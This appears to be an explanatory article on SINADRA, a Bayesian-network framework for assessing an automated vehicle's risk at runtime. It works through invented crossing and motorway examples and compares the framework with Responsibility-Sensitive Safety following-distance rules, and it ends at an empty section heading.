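# SINADRA, Fraunhofer IESE's situation-aware dynamic risk assessment for automated vehicles

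## Worst-case assumptions and the case for assessing risk while driving

SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) is a framework for software that estimates, during driving, how risky an automated vehicle's current situation is. Jan Reich of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich proposed it in *SINADRA* (2020), a four-page outline published in the proceedings of that September's European Dependable Computing Conference. A year later, in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) released a working open-source program built around a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each has a probability table conditional on the variables that directly influence it.

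An automated car is following another car towards a pedestrian crossing, both at 50 km/h, and a woman is standing near the kerb. Engineers call the automated car the ego vehicle because its risk is the one being assessed. If the woman steps out, the driver in front may brake hard, and the ego vehicle may run into the back of the car. Risk is the probability of such harm combined with its severity. A wet road mainly raises the probability, while a higher speed raises both the probability and the severity.

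Design time is when the manufacturer develops the ego vehicle, and runtime is when the vehicle operates, including this approach to the crossing. At design time, the engineers don't know whether the crossing will be busy or empty. They know only the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they are designing the vehicle for. So they make a worst-case assumption that covers the whole domain, which is that the car in front may brake as hard as its tyres allow at any moment. By ordinary stopping-distance arithmetic, a vehicle at 50 km/h that reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs a gap of about 26 metres if the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s². If the car ahead will brake no harder than the ego vehicle, 14 metres are enough. Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) means estimating the risk of the current situation at runtime, so that the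 ego vehicle could keep the long gap when the woman is at the kerb and a shorter one when the pavement is empty.

### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind SINADRA breaks down into four premises:

1. Assurance at design time, meaning the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe, must cover the worst case.
2. A vehicle built for the worst case is slow, or often unavailable.
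3. Most situations are not the worst case.
4. A vehicle can tell at runtime which kind of situation it is in.

If all four hold, a vehicle that assesses its own risk can drive faster most of the time and still drive cautiously when necessary. Trapp had already argued much of this with his colleague Gereon Weiß in 2019. Fraunhofer's *Dynamisches Safety-Management für autonome Systeme* quotes their wish to "consider the actual case instead of the worst case". Their main objection then was that strict worst-case assumptions would make autonomous systems impossible to develop at reasonable cost.

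Design-time assurance commonly covers the worst case. Carmakers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which analysts pair each possible malfunction with the driving situations where it could occur and rate the outcome. *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Haupt, 2025) describes the current form of this process as relying on worst-case operational assumptions. Analysts also rate how often a vehicle meets each situation, so rarity has some effect, but the most demanding combination of malfunction and situation sets the requirement. If R(s) is the risk in situation s, the design must account for the largest R(s) anywhere in the ODD, while dynamic assessment considers only R(s) in the current situation.

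Designers do not always have to assume the worst case, though. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW validated an approved Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road but may ask for a takeover. Before the vehicle goes on sale, engineers estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place. The design passes if the estimate is below a tolerated level. The engineers use Bayesian networks to capture cases in which one cause disables two supposedly independent safeguards. The method requires a tolerated level, but Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) observed in *Risk Management Core*, which Reich co-wrote, that the field still lacked a concise definition of "unreasonable" risk for automated driving. A low average risk also does not by itself make the vehicle adapt to its situation, so it would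 follow the same rule at a busy crossing as at an empty one.

Worst-case assumptions can slow a vehicle down. Fraunhofer IESE reports that in a project with Hitachi on automated buses, the system at first assumed pedestrians might suddenly move at the speed of an Olympic gold medallist, and that it had to wait at a crossing every time it met a pedestrian. At that speed, about 10 m/s, anyone within 20 metres of the road could reach it within two seconds, whereas at an ordinary walking pace only people within about three metres could.

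Beyond that example, Fraunhofer presents its case more confidently than the evidence warrants. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American traffic safety organisation, for the view that cars safer than human drivers would lose speed and comfort. It adds that German carmakers' pilot studies confirm passengers' impression of slow and hesitant vehicles. It gives no figures for either claim. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021) had made the same point about the pilots, also without figures. A car may also hesitate because it has poor sensors or a poor route planner, and passengers' impressions cannot distinguish those causes from an over-strict safety assumption.

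Worst-case assumptions also reduce a vehicle's availability. A vehicle that detects a fault in one of its sensors may have to stop, because the fault would be dangerous in the worst situation. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that the vehicle could often carry on if it could determine that the fault posed little risk in its current situation. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, which describes a project run by Kaiserslautern's robotics laboratory, RRLab, with IESE, calls the availability of commercial vehicles under worst-case assessment "unacceptable". The people behind these sources are mostly the same or closely connected. Peter Liggesmeyer, a co-author of the 2024 paper, also supervised Haupt's thesis. TU Braunschweig's *Workshop on Ensuring and Validating Safety for Automated Vehicles*,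 which comes from outside this group, states more generally that taking part in traffic always involves a trade-off between mobility and safety. This supports the claim that worst-case assumptions reduce availability, but doesn't show by how much.

The easiest premise to believe is that most situations are not the worst case. Schneider and colleagues point to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that sets minimum safe distances. Human drivers quite often keep less than these distances, but only a tiny share of those occasions end in a crash, because the car in front almost never does the worst thing it could.

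The most serious objection to this argument is that harm is not spread evenly over situations. Let q be the fraction of approaches to a crossing that are dangerous, m the probability that the runtime assessment mistakes a dangerous approach for an ordinary one, and h the extra harm expected when the vehicle then drives with a relaxed margin. Giving up the worst-case assumption adds q × m × h to the expected harm of each approach. In an invented example where q is one in a thousand and m is one in ten, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each passing 100 crossings a day, would enter a dangerous approach with a relaxed margin ten times a day. All the added injuries would come from the one approach in a thousand that is dangerous, while the time saved would come from the rest. Counting harmless situations therefore shows how much speed can be gained but little about how much safety would be lost, which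 depends on m.

Excess caution may itself cause accidents, which gives SINADRA a partial defence. A car that brakes for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. Schneider and colleagues suggest that overly cautious manoeuvres do not necessarily improve safety and may even reduce it, though they offer no measurement. If they are right, the sum above is wrong to treat the worst-case vehicle as a zero-harm baseline, but this does not lower m.

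SINADRA therefore depends on a vehicle being able to tell at runtime which kind of situation it is in, and to do so reliably in the rare situations where a mistake hurts someone. Rasmus Adler, who manages IESE's autonomous-systems programme, acknowledged the difficulty in 2020, the year the framework appeared. In a talk abstract that SafeTRANS published as *Assuring safety of autonomous systems*, he wrote that it was still unclear how to assure that a system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. He named SINADRA among the promising approaches to that problem.

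### From observed motion to visible causes

SINADRA extends the work of Patrik Feth, an earlier researcher at IESE. *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture* (Feth, Adler and Schneider, 2018) argues that vehicles facing frequent change and unknown contexts need to assess their own risk, and it presents a design centred on collision risk metrics. Feth's dissertation at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* (dated 2019, published 2020), starts from the observation that engineers cannot analyse during development everything an autonomous system might do in unforeseen situations. According to Schneider and colleagues, he contributed a taxonomy of dynamic risk assessment and a worked application to automated driving. The application rates collision risk with metrics for severity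 and for controllability, the extent to which the harm can still be averted.

Metrics in this family need very little information. Time to collision is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, assuming both vehicles keep their current speeds. Time headway is simpler, since it divides the same distance by the ego vehicle's speed alone. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) measured risk as the reciprocal of time headway, capped at 20 and scaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.21 means the ego vehicle would crash in 0.238 seconds if the vehicle ahead were stationary. They acknowledged that this overestimates risk, since the vehicle ahead is usually moving. They chose it partly because they needed many risky scenes to train a neural network, and metrics with better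 prediction models show no risk in most traffic scenes.

Feth's metrics leave out the road layout, the weather and the traffic rules, although every driver uses them, because Feth wanted metrics that would work in many different operational situations. Such metrics can use distance and speed, which exist on every road, but not features that only some places have, such as crossings, priority signs or merging lanes. Each of those features would also need its own model of how people behave around it. Schneider and colleagues call the resulting metrics "situation-agnostic". The metrics also omit lighting conditions and interactions between road users for the same reason. All of these features influence risk, and SINADRA's purpose was to include them in the assessment.

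At the crossing, the ego vehicle follows 20 metres behind the other car, and both are doing 50 km/h. The gap is not closing, so time to collision is infinite, and time headway is about 1.4 seconds. When the woman turns towards the road, neither number changes, and neither will until the driver in front brakes. A method that predicts from observed motion cannot detect the danger before then, but one that predicts from causes can raise the probability of hard braking as soon as she turns. If she turns two seconds before the driver brakes, the ego vehicle gains two seconds of warning, or 28 metres of travel.

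Reich and colleagues describe SINADRA's contribution as using probabilistic knowledge of causal factors that indicate a change in behaviour before the change occurs. Predictions from these factors are less certain than observations of the behaviour itself. A woman who turns towards the road, for example, may only be looking for a bus. The gain in speed comes from applying the same reasoning when such factors are absent. With no crossing and no pedestrian in view, the ego vehicle can treat hard braking as improbable and follow the car ahead a little more closely. This assumes that there are no causes beyond the visible ones, which would be wrong if a child were hidden behind a parked van.

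### Intel's part and the later funding

SINADRA has a narrow link to Intel. The 2020 paper has no Intel author, but Reich, Marc Wellstein and Ioannis Sorokos of IESE wrote the 2021 paper with Fabian Oboril and Kay-Ulrich Scholl of Intel. They published it through a workshop in Munich on 13 September 2021 and acknowledged partial support from the Intel Collaborative Research Institute on Safe Automated Vehicles (ICRI-SAVe). Oboril had experience relevant to the software. Intel's profile of him lists work on the open-source RSS library and on the scenario engine of CARLA, the simulator in which the team demonstrated the program.

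Intel opened the institute in Karlsruhe in October 2019, with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the research centres FZI and fortiss, and Fraunhofer at the opening conference. The Centre for Software Reliability's *ICRI-SAVe*, a project page from City, University of London, lists Fraunhofer IESE among the collaborators. City's share was $300,000 for the three years to September 2022, spent largely on mathematical models of safety, including the effect of road hazards. It is unclear whether the whole institute closed when City's project ended.

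The 2021 paper seems to be the only one on SINADRA that IESE and Intel wrote together. Schneider and colleagues went through the framework's publications in 2024 and cite no other with Intel authors; a 2022 paper on warehouse robots has co-authors from Hitachi instead. The computer science bibliography dblp lists four papers by Oboril for 2023, none with the IESE team. Intel's German laboratory also joined SafeADArchitect, a publicly funded project on automated driving in cities, but the consortium Intel announced includes Karlsruhe and FZI and no Fraunhofer institute. Both the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft and Intel Deutschland are among the 24 partners in a later and much larger project, Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*.

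IESE meanwhile secured other funding for dynamic risk management. In October 2021 it announced LOPAAS, a three-year project with IKS and the University of York on a safety architecture for autonomous systems, funded with 3 million euros from an internal Fraunhofer programme. Adler led the project. Its long-term goal, which had also motivated SINADRA, was to have vehicles drive faster and hesitate less by assessing risk more accurately.

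## How SINADRA turns a traffic situation into a risk estimate

SINADRA uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the driver in front will brake hard, based on what the ego vehicle has already detected, such as a woman near the kerb. It then works out the consequences of that braking.

### How a Bayesian network works

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised Bayesian networks in 1985. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) explains that he meant them as a model of how people combine data from several sources into one coherent interpretation. A network consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which run from each variable to the ones it directly influences. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability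 table, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values.

A small network for the crossing has three yes-or-no variables: whether a pedestrian is near the crossing, whether the ego vehicle's camera software reports one, and whether the driver in front is about to brake hard. Arrows run from the first variable to the other two. All the probabilities in this example are invented. A pedestrian is near the crossing on 10% of approaches. The camera software reports a pedestrian on 84% of the approaches where there is one and on 4% of those where there is none. The driver in front brakes hard on 20% of the approaches with a pedestrian near the crossing and on 1% of those without.

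The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A pedestrian, a camera report and hard braking therefore occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.84 × 0.20, or about 0.017.

This factorisation greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed in larger networks. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full table would need 1,023 separate probabilities. A network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 40. Fraunhofer gives this compactness as the reason its researchers use causal Bayesian networks, in which the arrows run from causes to effects. The network needs fewer probabilities because engineers leave out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that someone has to justify. In the small network, for example, leaving out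 an arrow between the camera report and the braking assumes that the two are unrelated once it is known whether a pedestrian is there.

The network becomes useful when the ego vehicle observes something. Suppose the camera software reports a pedestrian. Correct reports occur on 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.084 of all approaches and false ones on 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, so the probability that a pedestrian really is there rises from 0.1 to 0.084 / 0.120 = 0.7. The probability of hard braking follows from it:

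P(brake) = 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143

The same tables can also be used to infer causes from effects. If a parked van blocks the camera's view, the probability of a pedestrian stays at 0.1. If the driver in front then brakes hard, that probability rises to 0.02 / 0.029, or about 0.69, so a pedestrian is likely even though the ego vehicle's camera can't detect one. Time to collision would reflect the braking but not the higher probability of a pedestrian.

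Larger networks need proper algorithms for these sums, and computing time becomes a constraint. But engineers can trace the reasoning from the observations to the result, as Díaz de León Torres and colleagues point out. Someone who doubts the 0.143 can look up the four numbers behind it, which would be much harder with a deep neural network.

### Four steps from perception to risk

The Python program that Reich and colleagues published on GitHub in 2021 runs four steps in order. It detects the class of situation, infers another road user's behaviour intent (the manoeuvre they are about to make, such as braking hard or changing lane), generates a distribution of trajectories and computes the risk. The crossing example illustrates what each step contributes, again with invented figures.

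SINADRA detects the situation class from the ego vehicle's picture of its surroundings, including the road layout and the other road users. In this example, it labels the situation "following a car towards a pedestrian crossing". Drivers brake hard for different reasons at a crossing and on a motorway, so the label narrows down the causes to consider. A wrong label affects every later step. If the crossing's markings have worn away and the software labels the scene as ordinary car-following, the calculation may leave out the woman at the kerb.

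**Inferring behaviour intent.** The Bayesian network takes the relevant features of the scene, along with any uncertainty about them, and outputs a probability for each possible intent. Here it is 0.143 for hard braking and 0.857 for everything else. In the later paper *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a SINADRA network classifies the behaviour of a nearby road user, and a controller accounts for those probabilities when planning the ego vehicle's motion. The controller keeps the probability of violating its constraints below a chosen limit, and an emergency braking assistant handles the violations that still occur.

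**Generating trajectories.** This step takes the vehicles' intents and current motion and produces a range of possible future paths, each with a probability. A range is needed because drivers brake with different force, so knowing that a driver will brake hard isn't enough to tell whether two cars will collide. At the crossing, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres apart. If the ego vehicle reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in time as long as the car in front brakes at no more than about 5.4 m/s². Suppose the software generates 100 equally likely hard-braking trajectories. In 95 of them the car in front stays below that limit, in four it brakes at 6 m/s², and in one it brakes at 8 m/s².

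**Computing risk.** The last step compares these trajectories with the ego vehicle's own motion. Five of the 100 end in a collision, so hard braking leads to a collision with probability 0.05 at the present gap. Multiplying this by the probability of hard braking, 0.143, gives a risk estimate of about 0.007. If there were certainly no pedestrian nearby, the probability of hard braking would be 0.01 and the estimate would be 0.0005. Treating hard braking as certain would give 0.05, seven times the first estimate and a hundred times the second.

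These are only probabilities of a collision, and risk also depends on severity. By the same stopping-distance arithmetic, the ego vehicle hits the car in front at about 14 km/h if that car brakes at 6 m/s², and at about 25 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s². Let the slower impact have a severity score of 1 and the faster one a score of 5. The average severity of a hard-braking trajectory is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.09, and multiplying by 0.143 gives a risk score of about 0.013. For any number of intents and trajectories, this way of calculating risk is:

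Risk = Σ P(intent | observations) × P(trajectory | intent) × severity of the trajectory

The sum runs over every intent and every trajectory that could follow from it, and the severity is zero when nobody collides.

| What the ego vehicle takes to be true | Probability of hard braking | Probability of collision | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is near the crossing | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
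| A pedestrian is near with probability 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| The driver in front will certainly brake hard | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The trajectory at 8 m/s² accounts for a fifth of the collisions but more than half of the risk. A program that generated only typical hard braking would miss most of the risk, however good its Bayesian network was. The severity scores matter just as much. A score of 5 makes one impact at 25 km/h count as much as five at 14 km/h, and traffic data cannot determine whether that weighting is right.

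The top row of the table also slightly understates the risk, because the ego vehicle can never confirm with certainty that the crossing is empty. A pedestrian is present on about 2% of the approaches where the camera software detects nobody. Including these cases raises the probability of hard braking from 0.01 to about 0.013 and the collision probability from 0.0005 to about 0.0007. The extra risk is small here, but it grows quickly if the camera misses more people, for instance at night.

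Schneider and colleagues describe SINADRA's runtime monitor as software that runs alongside the vehicle's normal driving functions and classifies the risk of particular unsafe intentions. A class such as "high" is easier for the rest of the vehicle to act on than a score of 0.013, but someone has to decide where the boundaries between classes lie. Perception errors can also affect the result. Schneider and colleagues suggest rating the risk as high when the perception software's output is very uncertain, which would make the vehicle drive somewhat more slowly in fog or heavy rain.

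Reich and colleagues demonstrated the program in the CARLA simulator by estimating the risk of a front vehicle braking, the same kind of event as in the crossing example. CARLA can supply the exact position and speed of every simulated road user, so developers can run all four steps without first building a perception system. But simulated drivers brake according to a programmer's rules. Developers can use a simulation like this to show that the steps work together, but they need another source for the probability that a real driver brakes for a woman at the kerb.

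### Building a network for an operational design domain

Engineers choose the network's variables, draw the arrows between them and fill in the probability tables at design time. The vehicle only does the calculations at runtime, so its risk estimate can be no better than those choices. Reich and Trapp therefore made the design process part of the framework. They criticised earlier dynamic risk assessment for having no systematic way to assure it at design time. Their 2020 paper outlines how to construct and assure Bayesian networks for different ODDs, with the aim of deriving risk monitors systematically from models. They wanted these monitors to imitate how people reason about risk when their knowledge of a situation is uncertain.

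IESE's later work with Hitachi gives an idea of the order in which engineers work. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the team working on mobile warehouse robots first analysed the risks and the system's capabilities, then turned the results into models for runtime monitors. Fraunhofer IESE also says that the partners in the bus project converted their models into executable software with Digital Dependability Identities, a format that keeps a system's safety models together with the argument that the system is dependable. Schneider and colleagues report that researchers have also formally traced SINADRA's runtime models to the safety documents from design time. An assessor can then look up which hazard a variable in the network was included to address.

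The variables differ greatly between domains, so engineers can carry the method over from cars to drones but have to replace almost everything inside the network. A warehouse has no pedestrian crossings, but a worker's current task is a good clue to where the worker will walk next. Fraunhofer mentions using this clue, along with how people have previously moved at the same spot, to estimate whether someone will step into a machine's path. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a SINADRA network for search-and-rescue drones, which estimates the risk that a drone has missed a person when its detection software is uncertain. If missing someone there would be critical, the drone scans the area again immediately. Otherwise, it moves on to its next task.

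Filling in the tables is usually the slow part. Experts can supply the probabilities, but Díaz de León Torres and colleagues note that experts may find their knowledge hard to explain and that collecting it takes time. The alternative is to learn the tables, and sometimes the arrows, from observations. This can be as simple as counting. If drivers braked hard on 200 of 1,000 recorded approaches with a pedestrian near the crossing, the entry is 0.20. Rare events require far more recordings, because at a probability of 0.01 it takes about 10,000 approaches to observe 100 cases of hard braking. Each added parent also multiplies the number of rows. A variable whose five parents have three possible values each has 243 rows, and some combinations may hardly ever occur in the recordings.

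Engineers then have to check the network. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the network matches its specification and fits the data, from validation, which estimates how accurately it predicts. They also describe sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary each probability over a plausible range and see how the output changes. In the crossing example with a camera report, doubling the 0.20 to 0.40 nearly doubles the collision probability, from 0.007 to 0.014, while doubling the 0.01 to 0.02 barely changes it. At a crossing that is certainly empty, however, the estimate is proportional to the 0.01. That is also where the ego vehicle would use the estimate to justify a shorter gap, so the case for driving faster depends on the 0.01.

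Errors in the arrows are harder to find. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which uses Bayesian networks to estimate risk before a vehicle goes on sale, warns that a simplified network can be inaccurate when several probabilities depend on a common variable. Rain could be one such variable. In an invented example, half of all approaches are in the rain. Hard braking has a probability of 0.2 in the rain and 0.1 in the dry, and it leads to a collision with probability 0.09 in the rain and 0.01 in the dry. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The true average is 0.0095, about a quarter higher, because hard braking is both more common and more likely to lead to a collision in the rain. Adding rain to the network, with arrows to both variables, corrects the average. It also lets the ego vehicle use a probability of 0.018 when it is raining and 0.001 when it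 is dry.

That example also shows how SINADRA differs from the pre-sale method. Before sale, engineers need to know how often a scenario will occur, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* combines that rate with the probability of hazardous behaviour in the scenario. SINADRA doesn't need the rate because the vehicle is already in the situation. Its probabilities still apply only to the domain for which engineers built them, so the vehicle must also detect when it has left that domain. Schneider and colleagues consider it important to link the risk model to a formal model of the ODD, but in 2024 they described only first steps towards this.

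### Wellstein's lane-change network

Marc Wellstein, a co-author of the 2021 software paper, used machine learning on the highD dataset to develop a network that predicts lane changes for his master's thesis at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern the same year. Schneider and colleagues cite the thesis for SINADRA's method of building prediction models with machine learning at design time. The highD dataset contains vehicle trajectories that researchers recorded from drones over German motorways in 2018. Because the camera is overhead, the recordings show the traffic around a driver as well as the lane change itself, so they can reveal circumstances that tend to come before a change, such as a slower vehicle ahead and a free lane to the left.

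Other models predict lane changes from motion alone. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) presents a network that updates over time and combines three factors: whether a vehicle is moving sideways, whether there is room beside it, and whether there is room ahead and behind. It computes these from positions, sideways speeds, distances and time to collision. Sideways speed is strong evidence of a lane change, but it appears only once the manoeuvre has begun, whereas a slow lorry ahead, which could prompt one, is visible earlier.

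In a master's thesis at the University of Wuppertal, Raphael Korbmacher found that neural networks predicted changes to the left lane in highD with 96% accuracy and changes to the right with 95%. MOBIL, an older model that weighs a driver's advantage from changing lanes against the braking it forces on others, reached 93% for changes to the left. SINADRA needs accurate probabilities, which these scores do not measure. A classifier that picks the likelier outcome will predict "no lane change" whether the probability of a change is 0.20 or 0.01, and it will usually be right in both cases, but the probability used in the risk calculation differs by a factor of twenty.

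## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and what SINADRA could add to it

The ego vehicle needs a way to convert a probability estimate, such as a 14% chance of hard braking, into a distance to keep from the car in front. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE have suggested Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal driving rules that set minimum safe distances, as one way to do this. RSS comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems in Jerusalem that Intel bought in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

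### The following distance

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No driver can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot avoid a crash if the cars around it swerve into it. RSS therefore requires an automated car never to cause a crash and to allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Its five rules are to avoid hitting the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, not to take right of way that others haven't given, to be careful where visibility is poor, and to avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

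Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules with provable properties because test driving proves little. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, one-thousandth of the rate they attribute to human drivers. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the software.

The rule for following another car uses six quantities. The rear car, here the ego vehicle, travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The ego vehicle takes a time t to respond, may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The minimum safe gap is:

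d = max(0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The terms before the minus sign give the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop if it speeds up until it responds. The term after it is the front car's stopping distance. For example, if both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with t = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², 84 metres are enough.

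When the gap falls below d, the ego vehicle must respond within t and then brake at b_min or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for one car following another in a lane.

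Intel, which owned the company behind the model, presented RSS as a definition of fault on which industry and regulators could agree, and released an open-source C++ library for it. The library takes a list of surrounding objects, checks each one separately against the ego vehicle and returns limits on the ego vehicle's acceleration. According to Intel, it handles multi-lane roads, intersections and pedestrians, but not occlusions, so it does not account for the child hidden behind a parked van. The newest version on Intel's *Releases* page in November 2025 was 4.5.3, which added support for a newer operating system.

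RSS is still in use. Mobileye presents the five rules on its website and cites a 2019 Chinese industry standard that uses them. Researchers continue to extend the model, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026). Mobileye is now a listed company, but Intel held about 77.1% of its stock and 96.9% of the votes on 27 June 2026, according to Mobileye's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

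### Fixed bounds and human drivers

The ego vehicle's manufacturer can measure t, a and b_min, but not b_max, which describes the car ahead. A very high b_max covers almost every case but makes the ego vehicle extremely defensive. If b_max were infinite, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 159 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) compares this with how people drive, since nobody expects the car in front to brake like a racing car, and suggests tuning the values to local expectations. In its *Parameter Discussion*, Intel calls the values in its library "only suggestions and open for discussion".

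Published RSS parameter values differ enough to change the required gap considerably. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) quotes a set with a response time of only 0.3 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to highD, the motorway recordings that Wellstein used. Its b_min brings the RSS gap close to the German rule of thumb "halber Tacho", which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. The table shows the gap each set gives when both cars travel at 30 m/s.

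| Parameter values | t (s) | a (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 103 m |
| Same, with a lower bound on the front car's braking | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 84 m |
| *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 53 m |

Cutting the response time from 1 second to 0.3 shortens the required following distance by 33 metres, while lowering b_max from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens it by 19. In this example, a manufacturer could therefore reduce the distance more with a faster computer than with SINADRA, and without having to predict what another driver will do.

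The choice of values also affects how often human drivers break the rule. Schneider and colleagues' observation that people often break it comes from *On Responsibility Sensitive Safety in Car-Following Situations*, a 2021 analysis of the parameters on German motorways by Naumann, Wirth and colleagues, including Intel's Oboril and Scholl. At 108 km/h, the familiar two-second distance is 60 metres, which breaks the rule under the first three sets of values in the table and obeys it under the last. Frequent violations may therefore mean that people take risks, usually without crashing, or that the parameters are stricter than ordinary careful driving. Only the first explanation supports the claim that a vehicle needs to assess its situation to drive at a normal distance, because under the second, better fixed values would be enough.

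Fixed values still do not adapt to the situation. With RSS, the ego vehicle checks whether its gap is long enough for any behaviour within the bounds, whereas SINADRA estimates how probable a dangerous behaviour is at that moment. In the crossing example, with both cars at 50 km/h and *a* set to zero, the RSS gap is 26 metres whether the pavement is empty or a woman is standing at the kerb. RSS does respond to changing speeds and distances, and its visibility rule adds some caution near parked cars or bends, but Schneider and colleagues object that it contains no knowledge of how road users influence one another.

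### From a risk estimate to a shorter gap

Schneider and colleagues propose to supply that knowledge through dynamic risk management, a loop that runs throughout the drive. The vehicle monitors its surroundings and its own condition. It uses this information to assess the risk of the situation, which is SINADRA's part, and its own capabilities, such as how well it can currently see and brake. A planning step called dynamic risk control decides how to drive as efficiently as safety allows, and the vehicle carries out the plan.

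The capability assessment can use ordinary safety engineering. In IESE's method, Conditional Safety Certificates, engineers write guarantees during development and tie each one to conditions that the machine checks in operation. Schneider and colleagues illustrate it with a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so the tractor reports what it can guarantee about its own functions, and the baler sets a maximum speed accordingly.

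In a car that uses RSS, the loop could change the parameters while the car is moving. A capability assessment that detected worn brakes might lower b_min from 4 to 3 m/s², which would lengthen the motorway gap from 103 to 145 metres. SINADRA's estimate would affect b_max, because it bounds another driver's behaviour. Schneider and colleagues say only that dynamic risk management "could" adjust the parameters in this way, and give no formula.

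One possible formula sets b_max to the lowest deceleration that the front car has only a small, agreed probability of exceeding. In the previous section's invented figures, five of 100 hard-braking trajectories exceeded about 5.4 m/s², and one of those reached 8. Suppose the agreed probability is one in a thousand per approach. When the camera software reports nobody near the crossing, the chance that the front car brakes harder than 5.4 m/s² is about 0.0007, so the ego vehicle may use 5.4 as b_max and follow at 20 metres. When the software reports a pedestrian, the chance of braking at 8 m/s² is 0.0014, so the ego vehicle has to use 8 and keep 26 metres.

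Someone has to choose that one-in-a-thousand figure, and it is far too high. A vehicle that passes 100 empty-looking crossings a day would meet a driver who exceeded its bound about once a fortnight. A tolerable figure would be much smaller, which brings back the problem RSS was meant to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an event with probability p may well not occur in 1/p trials. For rare events, this happens more than a third of the time. To show that drivers exceed a bound on fewer than one approach in a million, engineers would therefore need several million recorded approaches of that kind.

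The formula for d also stops working if b_max falls below b_min. Its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the ego vehicle, so that the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If a very favourable estimate lowered b_max to 3 m/s² in the motorway example, with b_min still at 4, the formula would give a gap of 9 metres. The ego vehicle would need 15, because it would be closest to the front car while both were still moving at 12 m/s. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* identifies this problem in RSS and offers a more general way to calculate the distance. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) also treats collisions partway through braking as a separate case. With the original formula, b_max can be lowered only as far as b_min, which gives a distance of 46.5 metres.

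### When the estimate is wrong

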